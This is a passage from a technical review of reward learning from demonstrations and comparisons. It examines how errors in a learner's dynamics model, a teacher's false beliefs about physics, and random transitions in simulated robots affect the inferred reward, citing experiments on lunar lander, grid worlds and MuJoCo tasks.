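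They also object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters. Doubling a reward moves its parameters a long way without changing which policies are best, and a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. The objection is weaker for the lander task of Hong and colleagues, where the only unknown is the pad's position, because a small error in that position means a landing slightly off target. For a neural network with thousands of parameters, this distance means very little.

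However, Skalse and Abate's guarantee has to hold for every reward, so it fails if there is even one bad pair. The pairs in the engine example are large gambles that almost exactly cancel out. Few people value landing spots at −99 and 101 while caring only about a difference of 1. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards might remove such pairs, provided the true reward is not excluded.

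In practice, the effect of a dynamics error on the learned reward depends largely on how flexible that reward is. If the learner only has to infer where the pad is, it can't produce a strange gamble, and the reward error could plausibly grow steadily with the dynamics error. If the reward is a neural network that takes in the states before and after each step, it can represent such gambles, and Hong and colleagues' theory doesn't rule them out. Training might still favour simpler rewards, but this needs testing. Good results with one unknown parameter are therefore weak evidence about flexible rewards.

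Some experimental evidence supports the milder view. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Skalse and Abate published later in 2024, cites experiments by Chan and colleagues with several models of human irrationality. Wrong models led to large errors in the reward, but the errors fell as the models improved.

Neither theory predicts the score in a retraining test. Hong and colleagues say they can't bound performance in an unknown new environment, because its dynamics might amplify even a small disagreement between two rewards. Skalse and Abate's distance limits how much a policy can lose, but only under the dynamics used to calculate it.

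### When the teacher compares recordings

Comparisons can avoid much of this. If the teacher watches two recordings and judges what they see, the probability of each choice depends only on the two returns. The learner can calculate each return by adding up its candidate reward over the recorded states, which doesn't require a model of the dynamics. In the one-step example, a teacher who sees one landing at 0 and another at 0.3 will usually prefer the one at 0, and the learner can interpret that choice without a model of the wind.

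The dynamics matter again if the teacher judges an action by the outcome they expect, as in the earlier example of the late burn. They also matter if the recordings leave out something that affects the reward, because the learner then has to estimate it using a model of how it changes.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses this last case. The teacher has no false beliefs, but the learner has an imperfect model of the dynamics and of how observations depend on the hidden state. The learner uses this model to continually update a probability for each possible hidden state. Errors in the model cause errors in these probabilities, which distort the features that the learner adds up for each recording, and therefore the learned reward.

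Their first bound limits the error in the running estimate. At each step, the imperfect model adds an error of at most e, where e is proportional to the errors in the model's parameters. A factor α determines how much of the old error carries over. If α is below 1, the expected error in the estimate never exceeds e / (1 − α). With α at 0.5, for example, the expected error is at most 2e, twice the maximum error added in one step.

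Their second bound covers the reward. It has three parts:

- a sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons
- an error from the imperfect state estimates
- an error from a correction that keeps the calculation stable

Collecting more comparisons reduces only the first part. With Zolnouri and Cayci's choice of correction, the other two shrink with the square root of the error in the state estimates, so halving them requires cutting that error to a quarter. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that any error must remain.

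Zolnouri and Cayci tested this last stage on an artificial problem with 20 states, five actions and recordings of ten steps. They set the average error in the state estimates to between 0.05 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, and used between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. The reward error fell as the number of comparisons grew, was generally larger when the state estimates were worse, and always stayed below the theoretical bound. They added the errors to the state estimates directly, without running an imperfect model, so the experiment shows how bad state estimates affect the reward but not how wrong dynamics produce them. In a separate experiment on the first stage, the error in the estimates rose at first and then levelled off, as the theory predicts when α is below 1.

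The bound is hard to apply to control tasks, partly because it gets much worse with longer recordings. Two of its three parts include a factor that is about 10 in the experiment with ten-step recordings. With the same settings but 200 steps, roughly the length of a short lunar lander flight, that factor would be about 2 × 10¹⁷.

The condition that α stays below 1 is an even bigger obstacle. It requires any two states to lead to overlapping sets of next states under the same action. If the observations are moderately informative, with an overlap of 50% between any two states, the next-state probabilities have to overlap by more than 60%. A lander at the left edge of the screen and one at the right edge have no next states in common, so their overlap is zero and α is at least 1 whatever the observations are like. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict for nearly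 deterministic dynamics, which most simulated landers and walking robots have.

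## What happens when the teacher misjudges the machine, the wind or the ground?

People misjudge simple physics in consistent ways. A 1981 study by Caramazza, McCloskey and Green, cited by Hong and colleagues, found that people tend to underestimate the effects of inertia on moving objects. Researchers have measured how much such false beliefs distort the learned reward, and have tried to prevent this distortion by working out what the teacher believes.

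### How far a false belief moves the reward

Hong and colleagues began with three 8-by-4 grid worlds. A simulated teacher wants to reach a goal worth 3. A waypoint is worth 1 and lava squares are worth nothing. If the teacher enters the waypoint or lava, it gets stuck there. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The teacher underestimates this chance, so it takes a route to the goal that is riskier than it thinks. A learner that assumes the teacher knows the risk can explain this choice only by raising its estimate of the goal's value.

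The reward estimate got worse as the teacher's belief about the physics got worse, but small changes in the teacher's behaviour led only to small errors. The error rose fastest on the grid where the false belief changed the teacher's behaviour most, so the change in behaviour predicted the reward error better than the size of the mistake about the physics did. For the largest changes in behaviour, the reward error grew less than proportionally. This may be partly because the learner considered only goal values from 1 to 4, so it couldn't overestimate the goal by more than 1.

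In the lander task described earlier, where only the pad's position is unknown, Hong and colleagues trained a pilot for each of several false values of the engines' strength. Each pilot would fly almost optimally if its value were true. When the pilot overestimates the engines and falls short of the pad, the learner places the pad short of its real position. (This follows the paper's main text. In the appendix, the craft falls short when the pilot underestimates the thrust, which is hard to reconcile with the physics.) The experiment used 10,000 recorded steps per estimate and pads in three places. Larger mistakes about thrust again led to larger errors in the estimated pad position, with no sign of a small mistake causing a huge error.

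The learner chose among 32 possible positions, about 3% of the screen's width apart. If the pad kept its standard width, a fifth of the screen, an estimate two positions off would still be on the pad. Small errors in this task may therefore have very little effect on a policy's performance.

Hong and colleagues then replaced the artificial mistake with human ones. They trained one policy to imitate the flights of their ten human pilots and used it as the teacher. The learner's model of the teacher acted like the imitated humans with probability α and like a nearly optimal pilot otherwise. The reward error fell as α rose.

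The result at α = 1, the end of that trend, is unsurprising because the learner has an exact model of the teacher. A partly correct model also gave a partly correct reward, which is the more useful result. But a mixture is a mild kind of error, since at α = 0.5 the model gives every action at least half its true probability, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A model based on a wrong theory of how people misjudge gravity could give some common human actions almost no probability, and this experiment doesn't test that case. Merging ten people into one policy also hides any differences between their mistakes.

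### What one unknown number can show

When only one number in the reward is unknown, the effect of a false belief is easy to see. The true value is among the candidates and the rest of the reward is correct, so any consistent shift in the estimate must come from the learner's model of the teacher. These experiments are good evidence that ordinary mistakes about physics cause moderate errors in a simple reward.

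However, the learner has to estimate only the pad's position, so that is the only part of the reward it can get wrong. A pilot who uses little engine power may overestimate the engines or may want to save fuel. If only the pad's position is unknown, the learner has to explain the weak burns by changing its estimate of that position. If the fuel penalty is unknown too, the learner might locate the pad correctly but conclude that the teacher strongly prefers to save fuel. A policy trained on that reward could then use too little engine power wherever the pad was. Hong and colleagues also compared only the estimated position with the true one, and didn't train new policies on the learned rewards.

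### Working out what the teacher believes

A learner could avoid these errors if it knew what dynamics the teacher believed in. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) proposes estimating them with *inverse soft Q-learning*. Ordinary IRL assumes the dynamics and infers a reward, whereas this method uses tasks with known rewards to infer the dynamics under which the teacher's actions make sense. Fitting a model to the recorded next states would instead estimate the real dynamics, which may differ from what the teacher expected.

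The method fits a separate function Qᵢ for each known task i, which gives the value of every action, and a single model T of the believed dynamics, which all the tasks share. It minimises

Σ −log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum runs over the recorded actions and is small if the Boltzmann formula, applied to Qᵢ, makes them likely. In the second sum, δᵢ is the amount by which Qᵢ violates the soft Bellman equation. It equals the difference between Qᵢ(s, a) and the known reward plus the discounted value of the state that T predicts. The number ρ sets how heavily violations count. If the teacher keeps choosing an action that would be foolish under the real physics, the first sum is small only if Qᵢ gives that action a high value, and the second is small only if the reward and the predicted next state account for that value. The reward is fixed, so T has to change until it predicts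 that the action leads to a high-value state.

In a second stage, ordinary IRL uses T as the teacher's dynamics to infer the reward of a new task.

One known task isn't enough to identify T, because if the teacher always heads for the same target, a T in which their chosen actions lead straight there can explain anything they do. With several targets, T must be consistent with the teacher using the same controls for different purposes. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T so that the teacher can expect only outcomes that some action would really produce. This treats the teacher as someone who has mixed up the controls.

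One test used a 7 by 7 grid where any of the 49 squares could be the target. One simulated teacher had the four direction buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere, and another had them mixed up differently in different squares. The method's estimates of the teachers' beliefs became more accurate as the number of known tasks grew, and the consistent mix-up was much easier to recover. Another test used a point that accelerates when pushed, with a teacher who thinks each push sets its velocity directly and that inertia doesn't exist. This teacher makes the point swing back and forth around the target or leave the area. The method recovered both false beliefs from 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks.

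Reddy and colleagues tested reward recovery only on the grid, with the buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere. They trained a policy on each learned reward and measured how much true reward it collected. IRL failed when it assumed the teacher knew the real controls, but the same algorithm recovered accurate rewards when it used the estimate of the teacher's beliefs. This is strong evidence that correcting for the teacher's beliefs can work, but being wrong about which way a button moves you is a much cruder mistake than slightly misjudging thrust.

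### Twelve people and a lander

The lander study in the same paper tested whether knowing a player's beliefs helps a program assist them, not whether it helps recover rewards. Twelve people flew to nine possible landing sites, each a separate task with a known reward. Seven parameters, including engine power and game speed, set the game's physics. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of these and looked for the ones that best explained how people flew. Game speed mattered far more than the other six, so they then varied it alone. The best fit was a game slower than the real one. This matched the flights, in which players seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

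The program used this estimate to correct the controls. When a player pressed a button, the program worked out where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. Each player flew 45 times with this help and 45 times without, in varying order.

With help, players landed more often and crashed less (p < 0.0001). They made 84 actions a minute with help and 18 without. On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "I didn't crash" rose from 1.17 to only 3.00, so the game was still hard.

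Reddy and colleagues say these results give them confidence in the estimated beliefs, which they can't check directly in people. The results are weaker evidence than the grid test, because the help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%. A program that only damped the controls might have helped too, but the study didn't test one. Slow reactions could also explain the flights, since someone who can act only every few seconds may fly much like someone who thinks the game is slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues also note that people might understand the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding.

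The rewards in the known tasks were also partly guesses. They included penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the site, but players may have weighted these differently. If a player cares less about speed than the formula's penalty implies, the method may wrongly attribute their fast descents to a false belief about the physics.

### Teachers who improve with practice

Inverse soft Q-learning assumes that the teacher's beliefs stay the same throughout. Reddy and colleagues gave players 9 to 18 practice flights first, which makes this assumption more plausible, but a beginner's beliefs can change quickly.

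In the one-step landing from earlier, the teacher wants to land at 0 and the real wind moves the craft by 0.3. Suppose the teacher expects no wind at first and halves the error in this belief after each flight. The wind the teacher expects then averages 0.24 over ten flights. A learner that assumes the teacher always expected still air places the target at −0.24, although that assumption was right for the first flight. A learner that assumes the teacher knew the wind all along places the target at 0.06. With more flights, the second learner's error shrinks while the first learner's grows.

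Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, tried to track such changes. They trained a neural network to predict how each new observation changes a person's beliefs, fitting it to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible. To make this feasible, they approximated the physics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the best action under any belief.

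The simulated lander has only two state variables, tilt and rate of tilt. The pilot tries to keep the craft upright but misjudges how strongly the engine turns it. One simulated pilot adjusts this belief a little after every observation, and another ignores small surprises. With 50 demonstrations, the network's predictions of the pilot's beliefs improved as it fitted the pilot's actions better. A program then used these predictions to teach the pilot by blending its own commands equally with the pilot's. The pilots' beliefs became accurate much faster than through practice alone.

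Tian and colleagues also tested the method on people who steered a robot arm with hand gestures while software pushed the arm to one side. Twelve people provided data for the network, and another ten took part in the test. The teaching program exaggerated the sideways push at first. Participants gave commands that were significantly closer to optimal with teaching than without, although they didn't feel they understood the arm any better.

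The rewards were known in these tests of physical beliefs. In separate simulations, people understood the physics but their goals or preferences changed during the task. The network could represent changes in beliefs about physics or changes in goals and preferences, but Tian and colleagues decided in advance which kind it would infer. They also warn that if a person has some other bias, such as short-sightedness, the network will learn false beliefs that compensate for it.

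The simplest lesson for reward learning is to let teachers practise before recording them. If that isn't possible, the learning algorithm should at least allow the teacher's beliefs about the dynamics to differ between early and late demonstrations.

### Telling beliefs and rewards apart

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never reveal what someone wants. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner covers everything about how the person decides, including false beliefs. For any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. A pilot who keeps crashing may be trying to land and failing, or may be trying to crash. More data can't settle this, because the argument already assumes the learner knows the person's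 complete policy and the real dynamics.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour favours useless answers, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. For example, a reward of zero fits any behaviour if the planner ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. The program for this pair is barely longer than a program for the policy alone. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives the same behaviour, with a program of about the same length. They conclude that a learner needs assumptions about people that it can't get from observing them.

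The objection has less force if the teacher's only fault is a false belief about physics, because this rules out planners that seek the worst outcome or ignore the reward. Whether the remaining ambiguity goes away depends on the belief. In the one-step landing, a teacher who wants to land at θ and expects a wind w pushes by

u = θ − start − w

The learner can then infer only θ − w from the teacher's behaviour, wherever the craft starts. A teacher who wants to land at 0 and believes the air is still behaves exactly like one who wants to land at 0.3 and believes the wind is 0.3. If the teacher is told to land at 0, the learner can work out w from their push and use it in later tasks. Reddy and colleagues use known tasks this way, but the method works only if the teacher keeps the same belief about the wind in the new task.

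A false belief about the engine is easier to detect. Suppose there is no wind and the teacher thinks each unit of push moves the craft by k. To reach a target θ, they push by (θ − start)/k, so pushes from two starting positions are enough to find both k and θ. If they push 0.5 from −1 and 1 from −2, then k is 2 and θ is 0. But if the teacher may also dislike effort, we can no longer find k from the average pushes. A teacher who thinks the engine is twice as strong and a teacher who dislikes using it can push equally hard on average from every start. We can still find the target, because both teachers stop pushing when the craft is already there.

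This helps explain the mixed results of *joint estimation*, in which a learner infers beliefs and reward together without any known tasks. Reddy and colleagues compared their method, which uses known tasks, with a variant of SERD, an earlier algorithm that estimates both rewards and dynamics. On the grid with mixed-up buttons, the SERD variant did better than random but much worse than their method. They report that their algorithm also usually has trouble finding the right beliefs when the rewards are unknown.

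Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add an assumption about how accurate the teacher's beliefs are. Their learner looks for a reward and believed dynamics that give a high average value of

log π(a | s) + λ log T(s′ | s, a)

The first term is high if the explanation makes the teacher's action likely, and the second is high if the believed dynamics predict what happened next. A larger λ therefore means more confidence that the teacher understands the environment.

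They tried this on a 5 by 5 grid with 100 demonstrations by a teacher whose goal was the top right corner. With λ at 0.001, the learner put only 21% of its estimate of the target on the correct square. Its believed dynamics also included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. In effect, it attributed some of the teacher's behaviour to optimism instead of reward. The correct square got 43% with λ at 0.5 and 41% with λ at 10. A learner that fitted the dynamics first and then kept them fixed gave it 36%.

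The strong assumption worked because this teacher's beliefs were true. If the teacher were mistaken, a large λ would pull the estimated beliefs towards the real physics and reintroduce the error that joint estimation is meant to remove, while a small λ would make beliefs and reward hard to separate. Wei and colleagues also tested their method on Half Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, where their algorithms beat the alternatives in six of nine settings. But the demonstrations came from expert policies, and they leave biased teachers to future work.

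Joint estimation can do well if the learner knows what kinds of mistake are possible. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, simulated an agent that steers towards a "firefly" that blinks briefly and disappears. The agent senses its own movement only noisily, so it has to estimate where it is. The researchers trained one neural network to act well under a family of rewards and believed dynamics, then searched for the member of the family that best explained a particular agent's behaviour. With 500 recorded attempts, the estimates came close to the agent's true parameters. However, the agent belonged to the same family, so only its parameter values were unknown. A real person may make mistakes that the family doesn't include.

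Economists have the same difficulty when they infer preferences from choices made over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a foundational challenge for both fields that several rewards can explain the same behaviour. For groups of agents, *MA-UITD* (2026) estimates each agent's beliefs from its behaviour and uses them to infer a separate reward for each agent, but leaves inferring beliefs and rewards together to future work.

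### Comparisons, and the missing test on slippery ground

Recent work on comparisons comes close to testing misjudged wind or terrain. *CRED* (2026) uses lunar lander to learn how much a teacher cares about vertical speed and horizontal position. It chooses different wind powers so that the flights it shows reveal more about these preferences, and it learned more accurate rewards than two other methods. However, it does not vary the teacher's belief about the wind. Another of its tasks involves learning which surfaces, such as asphalt or grass, the teacher prefers a robot to cross. It does not test whether the teacher misjudges the robot's grip on them.

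*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested simulated teachers whose errors followed a pattern in three locomotion tasks. In one version, the chance of a wrong answer depended on how much the joint torques differed between the two recordings being compared. In another, the teacher made errors on pairs that scored almost equally under the learned reward. The learner used RIME, which is designed to filter out wrong answers. With 30% of answers wrong, the half cheetah averaged a return of 473 with random errors and 182 with errors on the nearly equal pairs. The order was reversed for the walker, which averaged 363 with random errors and 498 with errors on the nearly equal pairs. The results varied widely over five runs, but the kind of error matters as well as the number.

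A teacher with a false belief about friction would probably also make errors that depend on what the recordings show, but they could make those errors consistently. If they always mark down long strides because they expect the robot to slip, a reward that penalises long strides fits their answers, and a filter for surprising answers may remove nothing.

No published test seems to cover reward learning from a teacher who misjudges the ground under a walking robot. One could build such a test in Walker2d by training a teacher on the true reward with the wrong friction, then recording it with the correct friction. The mistake would have to change how the teacher walks without making it fall at once, since a recording of a few steps gives little evidence about any reward. The reward should have at least two unknown weights, such as one for speed and one for effort. A teacher who expects icy ground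 may push gently, and the learner could mistake this for a larger penalty on effort.

The test would need three learners: one that assumes the teacher knows the real friction, one that is given the teacher's false value, and one that must estimate that value. The difference between the first two would measure the harm from the false belief, and the third would show how much of that harm a learner can undo by estimating the belief. The test should also include a second teacher that has correct beliefs but less training, so that it collects the same true reward as the mistaken teacher. This would separate the effect of the false belief from the effect of poor walking. The final policies should also walk on ground with a different friction, because errors in the learned reward may not show on the original ground.

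People can't easily control six joints, but they can compare recordings. Some recordings should stop just as a foot lands, so that the teacher has to guess whether it will slip. Others should continue until the result is visible, so that the teacher's false belief would affect the answer much less.

The experimenter could also ask which of two continuations looks physically right. *RENEW* (2026) uses judgments of this kind to train models of the dynamics, on the grounds that people have strong intuitions about physics and easily spot implausible movements. The lander players show that people's sense of forces and speeds can be poor, even though they know that walls are solid. Such judgments would still be useful in a test of misjudged friction, because they would reveal how much friction the teacher expects, separately from what they want the robot to do.

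## Can a reward be recovered when a walking robot's movements are partly random?

MuJoCo's walking robots move deterministically unless an experimenter adds noise. Even if the teacher accounts for the noise and the learner faces the same noise, the learner can still treat chance outcomes as ones the teacher intended.

### Where the noise enters

One option is to let the simulator work out the next state and then add a random number to each part of it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise:

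s′ = f(s, a) + η

Here f is the simulator's normal result and η is the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.

State noise moves the robot without applying any force. At a noise level of 0.1, each joint of the half cheetah typically jumps by about 6 degrees per step, 20 times a second. A jump can leave a foot inside the floor or bend a knee past its limit, poses that normal movement would not produce. On the next step, the physics engine pushes the foot back out, which can throw the robot upwards with a force largely unrelated to its motor torques. State noise can also shift the whole body sideways in mid-air, which its joint motors cannot do.

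Noise on the action is closer to what happens in a real machine. The experimenter changes the torques and the simulator computes the resulting motion, so the robot only takes poses that some torques could produce. However, MuJoCo limits each torque command to a fixed range, which can make the noise lopsided. If a policy outputs the maximum command of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, upward noise has no effect and the average command falls to about 0.8.

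Occasional random actions cause rare, large errors instead of constant small ones. The learner sees a stochastic transition if the recording contains the action the teacher chose, but a teacher who sometimes makes mistakes if it contains the random action the robot carried out. Liu and colleagues used random actions only to create faulty demonstrations.

Papers are not always clear about where the noise enters. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 "to the environmental interaction steps". The noise probably acts on the controls rather than the state. In one task, the robot balances a pole on a cart, and Gymnasium ends the run if the pole tilts by more than 0.2 radians. State noise of that size would end about 69% of runs on the first step, but the teacher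 kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps.

### How luck comes to look like a choice

Suppose a walking robot reaches a ditch. Stepping around it is worth 1. Leaping has a 50% chance of landing, worth 3, and a 50% chance of falling, worth −5, so it is worth −1 on average. A Boltzmann-rational teacher with β = 1 who knows these odds chooses to leap about 12% of the time.

*Maximum-entropy IRL* makes the probability of a whole trajectory (its full sequence of states and actions) grow exponentially with its total reward. Multiplying in the probability of each transition, the adjustment for random dynamics mentioned earlier, isn't enough, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain. At the ditch, the corrected formula gives these predictions:

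| What happens | Weight in the formula | Predicted frequency | Real frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot steps around | e¹ = 2.72 | 21% | 88% |
| It leaps and lands | ½ e³ = 10.04 | 79% | 6% |
| It leaps and falls | ½ e⁻⁵ = 0.003 | 0.03% | 6% |

The formula predicts that the teacher usually leaps and almost never falls, although no policy can land more than half its leaps. Gleave and Toyer describe this as letting the teacher get a better outcome at a "log cost". For landing, that cost is log 2, or about 0.69 points, and a landed leap is still worth more than a step after subtracting it.

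*Maximum causal entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart developed, assigns probabilities to the teacher's actions instead, and each action can depend only on what the teacher knew at the time. This is the teacher that the soft Bellman equation describes. Without discounting, the two methods value an action as follows:

causal: r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

whole trajectory: r(s, a) + log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′)

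The causal method averages over the possible outcomes, so it assigns the leap a value of −1. The whole-trajectory method gives most of the weight to the best outcome, so it assigns the leap a value of 2.31. The two formulas are equal in deterministic tasks, where each action has only one possible result.

The names refer to entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Both methods find the least predictable behaviour that fits the data, but the whole-trajectory method also counts the unpredictability of the environment. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy". If stepping, landing a leap and falling from one had equal rewards, the uncorrected method would predict a leap two thirds of the time, only because a leap can end in two ways.

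The whole-trajectory method also learns the wrong reward. Suppose the rewards for stepping and falling are known, and the learner has to infer the reward for a landed leap, which is really 3. Given unlimited demonstrations with the real frequencies above, the causal method recovers 3, but the whole-trajectory method gives about −1.1. Its formula assumes that the teacher could have landed a leap almost whenever they wanted, so the method treats the rarity of landed leaps as evidence that the teacher dislikes them. A policy trained on this reward would usually walk around the ditch even on ground where every leap succeeds.

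Luck can also distort the causal method's results when there are few demonstrations. One way to fit the method is to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which ignores whether the leaps landed. Another is to adjust the reward until the learner's policy lands as many leaps, on average, as the teacher did. Gleave and Toyer's proof that the two approaches are equivalent requires the recorded transitions to occur in their true proportions. If 2 of 20 demonstrations are leaps and both land, fitting the actions gives a landed leap a value of 2.6, while matching the landings gives 4.2. If both fall, fitting the actions still gives 2.6, but matching the landings pushes the value down without limit.

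In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned this problem into a four-state test. The agent can take a safe two-step path to a goal with a reward of 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state with a reward of −100. Over 15 runs with optimal demonstrations, the whole-trajectory method did poorly and the causal method did well. They say the other algorithms in their tests avoid the problem by treating each state and action separately. One of these was adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), although the theorems about AIRL in Gleave and Toyer's primer all require deterministic dynamics.

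The error should usually be much smaller for a robot with slight state noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the value of the next state changes with slope g, the whole-trajectory method overvalues an action by roughly σ²g²/2. With a slope of 10 points per unit, that is 0.5 points at σ = 0.1 and 0.005 at σ = 0.01. If the method overvalues every action by the same amount, the teacher's predicted choices don't change. The error matters when the amounts differ, as when one action brings the robot close to a fall and another keeps it well clear.

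### Judging the outcome or the decision

Luck can also affect comparisons. Suppose the teacher watches one recording in which the robot steps around the ditch and another in which it leaps and lands. The usual model counts only the reward in each recording, so it predicts that the teacher prefers the lucky leap 88% of the time. But a teacher who knows how risky the leap is might prefer the recording in which the robot steps around the ditch.

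*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes a model of such a teacher based on *regret*, the expected return lost when the decisions in a recording are worse than the best ones available. According to the paper, when transitions are random, the best action can bring a lower return than a worse one. At the ditch, stepping has a regret of 0 and leaping has a regret of 2, whether or not the robot lands. The regret model therefore predicts that the teacher prefers the step 88% of the time.

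Either way of judging works if the learner knows which one the teacher uses. If the teacher judges outcomes and the learner assumes so, the learner can recover the differences between the three values, and a policy trained with the right odds will rarely leap. If the teacher judges decisions but the learner assumes outcomes, the learner will value a landed leap at 2 points less than a step, when it is worth 2 points more. If the teacher judges outcomes but the learner assumes decisions, the teacher's answers about leaps look contradictory. When half the recorded leaps land, the learner estimates that leaping is only about 0.2 points worse than stepping, instead of 2.

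*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes regret as a better model of real human preferences than partial return, the sum of rewards in a clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the two models are equivalent if the transitions are deterministic and both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends. Noise makes the transitions random, and short clips of a walking robot usually start in different states and stop before the task ends.

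There seems to be no published test of reward recovery with noisy walking robots. A test could compare two short recordings with the same starting pose and torques but different noise, so that they differ only in luck. A teacher should prefer the luckier recording if they judge outcomes, but have no preference if they judge decisions.

### Why mild noise sometimes helped

Liu and colleagues' benchmark compares several noise levels, but its learner already knows the reward and has to infer a *constraint* instead, such as a region the teacher never enters. For example, the half cheetah earns reward for distance covered and runs backwards more easily than forwards, but the teacher never goes further back than −3. Liu and colleagues train a policy on the known reward and the inferred constraint, then count how often the policy breaks the real constraint.

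The four methods generally worked until the noise reached about 0.1. This includes two that use a whole-trajectory formula, which might be expected to fail in random environments. The error estimated above is 100 times smaller at a noise level of 0.01 than at 0.1, which may be why these two worked under mild noise.

The threshold may also have a simpler cause. If the noise affects the robot's horizontal position, it adds up over the run. At a noise level of 0.1, the typical drift over 1,000 steps is about 3 units, which is the distance to the boundary. This drift alone would carry a motionless robot across the boundary at some point in about a third of runs. At 0.01, that would practically never happen.

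Mild noise reduced violations for two of the methods, which had broken the half cheetah's constraint in 40% and 47% of test runs without noise. The other two methods never broke it without noise, so their violation rates could not fall. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise making the inferred constraints stricter, but a stricter constraint isn't necessarily more accurate. In their grid worlds, which had no added noise, the inferred forbidden region was already larger than the true one in most settings. Fewer violations under noise may therefore mean that the learner became more cautious without getting better at inferring what the teacher avoids.

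### Putting the expected next state into the reward

Zhan and colleagues tested reward learning itself, with stronger noise. Their method is *adversarial*, meaning that one network, the discriminator, learns to tell the teacher's behaviour from the learner's, while the learner's policy is trained to make the two hard to distinguish. They compared it with three other adversarial methods. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) learns to imitate but isn't designed to produce a reusable reward, AIRL also extracts a reward, and discriminator-actor-critic (DAC) reuses old experience to train in fewer steps.

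The new discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the teacher as exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), where π is the learner's policy and

f(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[φ(s′) | s, a] − φ(s)

R is the learned reward, and φ is a learned function that acts roughly like the value of a state. AIRL uses φ of the next state that actually occurred. At the ditch, φ might be 3 after a landing and −5 after a fall, so the same decision would get very different scores, and the discriminator would need many examples to average out the randomness. Zhan and colleagues instead average φ over the next states that a learned dynamics model predicts, which gives −1 for every leap if the model is accurate.

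The dynamics model is a group of seven neural networks, each predicting a range of next states. It also generates artificial four-step trajectories, which give the policy extra training data without using the simulator.

Zhan and colleagues also bound how much errors in this model can affect the reward, with a bound similar to the earlier one for tasks with several agents. Their bound grows with the number of states, so it gives no guarantee for a walking robot, which has infinitely many.

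The experiments covered five MuJoCo tasks, with 10, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations and a noise level of 0.5. On the three locomotion tasks, GAIL and AIRL trained for 10 million steps, while DAC and the new method trained for 1 million. The table shows the best scores on those three tasks.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Teacher | GAIL | AIRL | DAC | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 10 | 1,786 | 1,267 | 2,092 | 1,000 | 2,408 |
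| Hopper | 100 | 1,490 | 2,386 | 2,790 | 993 | 2,821 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,516 | 2,747 | 2,744 | 2,007 | 2,859 |
| Half cheetah | 10 | 1,567 | 369 | 464 | 10 | 889 |
| Half cheetah | 100 | 1,121 | 398 | 556 | 616 | 1,108 |
| Half cheetah | 1,000 | 1,114 | 736 | 709 | 1,046 | 1,163 |
| Walker | 10 | 3,109 | 1,263 | 1,171 | 101 | 2,509 |
| Walker | 100 | 3,295 | 956 | 1,741 | 416 | 3,311 |
| Walker | 1,000 | 3,269 | 1,430 | 3,051 | 3,531 | 3,498 |

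The new method beat the other three in eight of the nine rows, though its lead over AIRL on the hopper with 100 demonstrations is well within the variation between runs. The noise made these tasks much harder. Without noise, the teacher scored 13,499 on the half cheetah, where DAC beat the new method by 10,102 to 6,510. The two pendulum tasks were less informative, because all four methods got a perfect score on the single pendulum and none reached 200 on the double pendulum, where the teacher scores about 9,360 without noise.

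The teacher's score is a weak reference here. On the hopper, the new method scored nearly twice as much as its teacher, so the teacher was far from the best possible policy. The half cheetah's teacher scored 1,567 in one row and 1,121 in the next, a gap about six times the variation between its runs. The demonstrations in those rows probably came from different policies. If so, comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

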